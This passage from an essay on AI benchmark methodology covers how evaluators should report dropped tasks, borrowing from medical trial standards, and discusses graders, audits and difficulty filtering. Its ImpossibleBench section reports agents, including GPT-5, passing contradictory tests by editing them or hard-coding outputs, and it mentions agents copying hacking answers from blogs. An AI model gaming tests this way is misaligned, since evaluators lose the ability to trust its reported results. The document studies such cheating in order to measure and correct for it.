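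The argument for this shortcut is reasonable. A run that succeeded with 2 million tokens did not need more, so repeating it costs money and should add little, while a run that stopped at the limit might have succeeded with more tokens. But a model can also fail by submitting a wrong answer with most of its tokens unused. Repeating that run gives the model a second attempt as well as a higher token limit.

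The benefit of a second run depends on how much results vary from run to run. Suppose the model has an independent 50% chance of solving each task at the horizon on each run. It would solve half of them on the first run and half of the rest on the second, or 75% in total, without any increase in the limit. If its odds of success improve by the same factor at all task lengths and β is 1, this would triple the horizon from 3.1 to 9.3 hours, most of the way to 10.5.

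METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that repeating failed runs has a smaller effect. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, repeating each failed run once raises the overall success rate from 50% to about 58%. On the same assumptions about the curve, the horizon would rise only from 3.1 to 4.3 hours, and the larger limit would explain most of the increase to 10.5 hours. Lyptus Research could separate the two effects by also repeating the failed runs with the original limit.

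The 10.5-hour figure is not comparable with the 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had only 2 million tokens. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, avoids this problem in its own cyber time horizons by giving every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this limit makes models look less capable than they are, and it has used up to 100 million tokens in other hacking experiments. AISI also warns that its longer horizons depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

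## How to report exclusions so that readers can correct for them

Medical researchers had to deal with missing results long before AI evaluators did. Randomised trials assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, but some patients stop the treatment or lose contact with the researchers before the trial ends. Since 1996, medicine has had a standard for reporting what happened to these patients, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), and much of it would work for AI evaluations too.

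### How medical studies account for missing patients

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials, which consists of a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram shows how many people the researchers considered for the trial, how many remained at each stage, how many left and why, and how many were in the final analysis.

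Researchers who follow the checklist state whom they included in each analysis. The usual recommendation is to include everyone who entered the trial, even patients who stopped the treatment. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 20 stop because it makes them ill, and none of those 20 recovers. If 48 of the other 80 recover, the recovery rate is 60% among those who finished the treatment but 48% among those who started it. A patient deciding whether to start needs the 48% figure. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* points out that patients whom researchers exclude after assigning the treatments are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

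*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, explains that excluding patients before treatments are assigned doesn't bias the comparison between treatments, but does limit the patients to whom the result applies. Similarly, AI evaluators who drop tasks before running any model can still compare the models with each other, but the success rates may not hold for the full set of candidate tasks.

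A standard doesn't guarantee good reporting. The guide cites an analysis of 283 trial reports from leading medical journals, in which 84% had at least one poorly justified exclusion rule. In another review, 41% of the published papers contained eligibility rules that were not in the original plan. Hopewell and colleagues cite a more encouraging review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items, but they caution that this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the difference.

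Studies of diagnostic tests are closer to AI evaluations, because they also measure how often something gives the right answer. Reviewers use a tool called QUADAS-2 to judge the quality of these studies, including whether the researchers avoided inappropriate exclusions. If researchers leave out patients who are hard to diagnose, the test looks more accurate than it is.

Lijmer and colleagues measured a closely related effect in studies of medical tests in 1999. Some studies had tested people already known to be ill and a separate group of healthy people, which leaves out most of the doubtful cases. The diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of a test's accuracy, was about three times as high in these studies as in studies of the patients doctors would normally test. A test that is right for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people has a ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the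 test look right for about 87% of each group.

### Seven practices for AI evaluations

The cases in the earlier sections suggest seven practices, each of which prevents a particular error.

| Practice | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the exclusion rules before running any model | Dropping tasks because a favoured model failed them |
| Count the dropped tasks at each step, by reason | Mistaking a solvability filter for the removal of broken tasks |
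| Publish a list of the dropped tasks | Arguments that outsiders can't settle about whether a task was broken or hard |
| Report results on both the evaluation set and the candidate set | Treating an inflated rate as the rate for all candidates |
| Give worst-case bounds where results are missing | Assuming that the missing results would have matched the others |
| Score partial runs over the full set | Raising a score by skipping tasks the model would have failed |
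| Use new testers for the human baseline | Crediting people with successes that decided which tasks stayed in |

Rules fixed in advance can't cover every problem, because evaluators often notice a faulty task only when they read a model's answer to it. The CONSORT guide asks researchers to report when and why they changed their plans, since a change made after seeing results carries a different risk of bias. AI evaluators can do the same for each late exclusion and give the score with and without it.

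Evaluators can list dropped tasks without revealing their content. For public vulnerabilities, the CVE numbers are enough, and the makers of a private test can publish a code number for each task and the reason it was dropped. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, recommends publishing a single file with one row for each combination of agent and task. This takes almost no extra work because evaluators already have the results. With such a file for EnIGMA, readers could have calculated its exact score on Palisade's 85 hacking tasks instead of estimating it.

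Fang and colleagues could not test an agent on the whole candidate set. Evaluators in this position can still publish the number of missing tasks and the bounds on the success rate.

### A sample disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented evaluation with 100 candidate tasks.

> The team selected all 100 vulnerabilities that met its subject and date criteria, and fixed its exclusion rules before running any model. It excluded 28 tasks: 6 were defective, 9 needed software the team could not license, and 13 were left unsolved by two engineers who spent eight hours on each. The agent had one attempt per task and solved 54 of the remaining 72 (75%). The team also ran the agent on the 13 tasks the engineers could not solve, using a grader that needs no reference solution, and the agent solved 2. Across the 94 candidates not known to be defective, the agent would have solved between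 56 and 65 (60% to 69%), depending on how it did on the 9 tasks it could not attempt. If the 11 tasks that nobody solved are also defective, the upper limit is 78%. Three engineers who had not helped select the tasks each tried all 72, with two hours per task, and succeeded in 130 of 216 attempts (60%). An attached file lists all 100 candidates, the reason for each exclusion and every result.

Readers can use these numbers to recalculate the success rate for the tasks they care about. Someone interested only in freely available software can leave out the nine licensed programs and get 56 out of 85, or 66%. A reader who saw only the 75% could not do this. Apart from the human baseline, the disclosure required 13 extra runs and a record of decisions the team had to make anyway.

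### What current guidance asks for

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned their review of agent benchmarks into a checklist. The published version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items on task design, grading and reporting. It requires that "each task is verified to be solvable" and that the benchmark include an automatic solver for all of its tasks. Other items call for confidence intervals, human or other non-AI baselines, and the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

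None of the 43 items covers how many candidate tasks the makers dropped. The closest is a request to describe the steps they took to prevent, find and correct flaws, which they could do without giving any counts.

A benchmark can therefore satisfy the checklist's solvability items by filtering out tasks not shown to be solvable. Zhu and colleagues cite CVE-Bench as an example of good practice in verifying solvability. Its makers, some of whom also wrote the checklist, did this by leaving out vulnerabilities they could not reproduce, and they did not say how many. Epoch AI's collection of open Erdős problems would fail both solvability items because nobody knows the solutions, but its readers know exactly how many problems each model was tested on.

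Requiring proof that a task is solvable keeps evaluators from blaming an agent for a defective task, and requiring a count of exclusions lets readers see how many hard tasks may be missing. The two requirements conflict only if evaluators exclude every task that lacks proof. Evaluators can instead keep those tasks, label them as unproven, and report their success rate separately. That rate has an uncertain denominator because some of the tasks may be impossible, but each task an agent solves without cheating moves to the proven group.

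Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their graders, and none met every reporting requirement. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Two proposals from 2026 would make defective tasks easier to find. Ndzomga asks for results on every task, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, ask evaluators to examine the records of what agents did. But tasks that evaluators dropped before running an agent have no results or records, so a separate count of them is still necessary.

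### Why evaluators should not keep every task

Keeping every candidate task would count an agent's failures on defective tasks against it, although the rule would be simpler and would remove selection bias completely. In OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks were also 28% of the Chrome tasks, so the agent must have been capable of solving essentially all of them.

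Keeping every task can also make scores too high. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent passed every task with a request it should refuse, because the grader checked only that the booking database stayed the same.

The right response to these impossible requests is to look up the ticket, apply the airline's rules and refuse, so they are not defective tasks in the usual sense. Dropping them would remove a useful test, since an airline doesn't want an assistant that grants every request. The better remedy is to have the grader check that the agent looked up the ticket and explained the refusal.

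Evaluators should also report results for possible and impossible tasks separately. Suppose an agent completes half of the possible requests but wrongly grants all the impossible ones. Its overall score is 31%, below the 38% scored by an agent that does nothing. Separate rates show that the first agent completes 50% of possible requests and refuses none of the impossible ones, while the do-nothing agent completes none and refuses everything. According to the checklist's code page, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a patch to τ-bench now prevents the do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%.

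### Impossible tasks as a check for cheating

Evaluators can also create impossible tasks to find out whether an agent cheats. *ImpossibleBench* does this with programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. A language model changes the tests so that they contradict the written description of the task, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the correct answer is 2. The agent has instructions to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

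The changed tests could be faulty, so the researchers tried each changed SWE-bench task with the original correct fix and with no fix. Both should fail. The researchers removed every task where either one passed, and they report removing 8.8% of the tasks with one altered test result and 3.4% of those with two contradictory tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions were to stop and report any flawed test.

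A group of impossible tasks could help readers correct an ordinary success rate. Suppose an agent passes 80% of ordinary tasks and 50% of impossible ones, which it can only do by cheating. Suppose also that it cheats just as often on ordinary tasks that are too hard for it. If h is the share of ordinary tasks it solves honestly, then h + 0.5 × (1 − h) = 0.8, so h is 60%. The correction only makes sense if both groups of tasks run under the same conditions. *ImpossibleBench* let agents read and edit the tests, whereas SWE-bench normally hides them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero.

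Evaluators can keep running a defective task after they remove it from the success rate. If an agent passes a task that no correct solution should pass, the agent may have cheated or seen the answer in training. The evaluators may also have been wrong to call the task defective, as OpenAI may have been about some of the SWE-bench tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

### Automated audits and log review

Checking thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use AI for the first pass. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The agent reads a task's instructions, files and tests, and cites evidence for each fault it finds. It classifies a fault as major if the fault makes the task unsolvable, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could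 work around it.

The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in tests of AI safety. Removing tasks with reported faults raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of models.

That rise is a correction only to the extent that the auditor is right. Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix. The auditor found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Ten of its 24 findings for those tasks did not fully match any of the maintainers' fixes, though some of the ten may be real faults that the maintainers missed. The researchers also checked 11 of its findings on other tasks by hand, and 8 were fully correct.

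With error rates like these, dropping every flagged task would probably remove some that are hard but solvable. An AI auditor might also call a task unsolvable because it can't see how to solve it, and the audit would then be another filter that removes tasks AI fails to solve. A person should check the flagged tasks before anyone drops them. A working reference solution, or a success by any agent that didn't cheat, should count strongly against removal.

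The auditor can work from the task alone or also read records of agents' attempts. Reading the task alone keeps models' results from influencing the verdict. The records reveal more faults, but evaluators need to include successful attempts as well as failures to avoid the one-sided corrections of OpenAI's first SWE-bench audit.

An agent's logs list its commands, the output it received and often its reasoning. They can show why an attempt failed. If a program was missing or the grader rejected a correct answer, the test was at fault. If everything worked and the agent chose a bad approach, the task was probably too hard for it. On CORE-Bench, for example, a grader that accepted too narrow a range of numbers lowered the measured performance of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Logs can also reveal false successes, such as when agents found the answers to hacking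 exercises in online blogs.

Kirgis and colleagues applied this method to τ-bench's airline tasks. They measured pass^5, the share of tasks an agent solves in all five attempts, which is much stricter than pass@5. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated the leading agents' results by nearly 50%.

Even occasional faults have a large effect on pass^5. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and sometimes makes mistakes. If it gives the agent wrong information in 10% of conversations and this always causes a failure, an otherwise perfect agent passes all five attempts only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Removing every task with such a failure would be excessive, because evaluators can keep the tasks by fixing the simulated customer and rerunning all the attempts.

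### Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty

Some evaluators deliberately drop sound tasks to save money. Ndzomga tested a rule that keeps only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier agents' attempts, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails are of little use for ranking agents. The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. It was unusable on an eighth, which had only four tasks in that range.

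Ndzomga selected tasks using some agents' results, then used those tasks to predict the ranks and full scores of other agents. The predicted ranks were close to the ranks on the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The predictions of absolute scores were less reliable and explained about 67% of the variation between agents, even after a statistical adjustment for the missing tasks.

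A small example shows why ranks survive better. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy, 40 medium and 30 hard tasks.

| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Full score | Score on medium tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 40 | 5 of 30 | 65% | 75% |
| Weaker | 25 of 30 | 12 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 37% | 30% |

The stronger agent leads on both sets, but its score rises by 10 points on the reduced set while the weaker agent's falls by 7. Ndzomga therefore advises evaluators to publish rankings from a reduced set rather than absolute scores. If they need absolute scores, they should publish predicted scores for the full benchmark with confidence intervals.

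When Ndzomga tested agents built with software that had played no part in selecting the tasks, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order. The rule also drops tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, so a new model gets no credit for solving them. Ndzomga recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in capability. The study could measure these losses only because both leaderboards it used publish each agent's result on every task.
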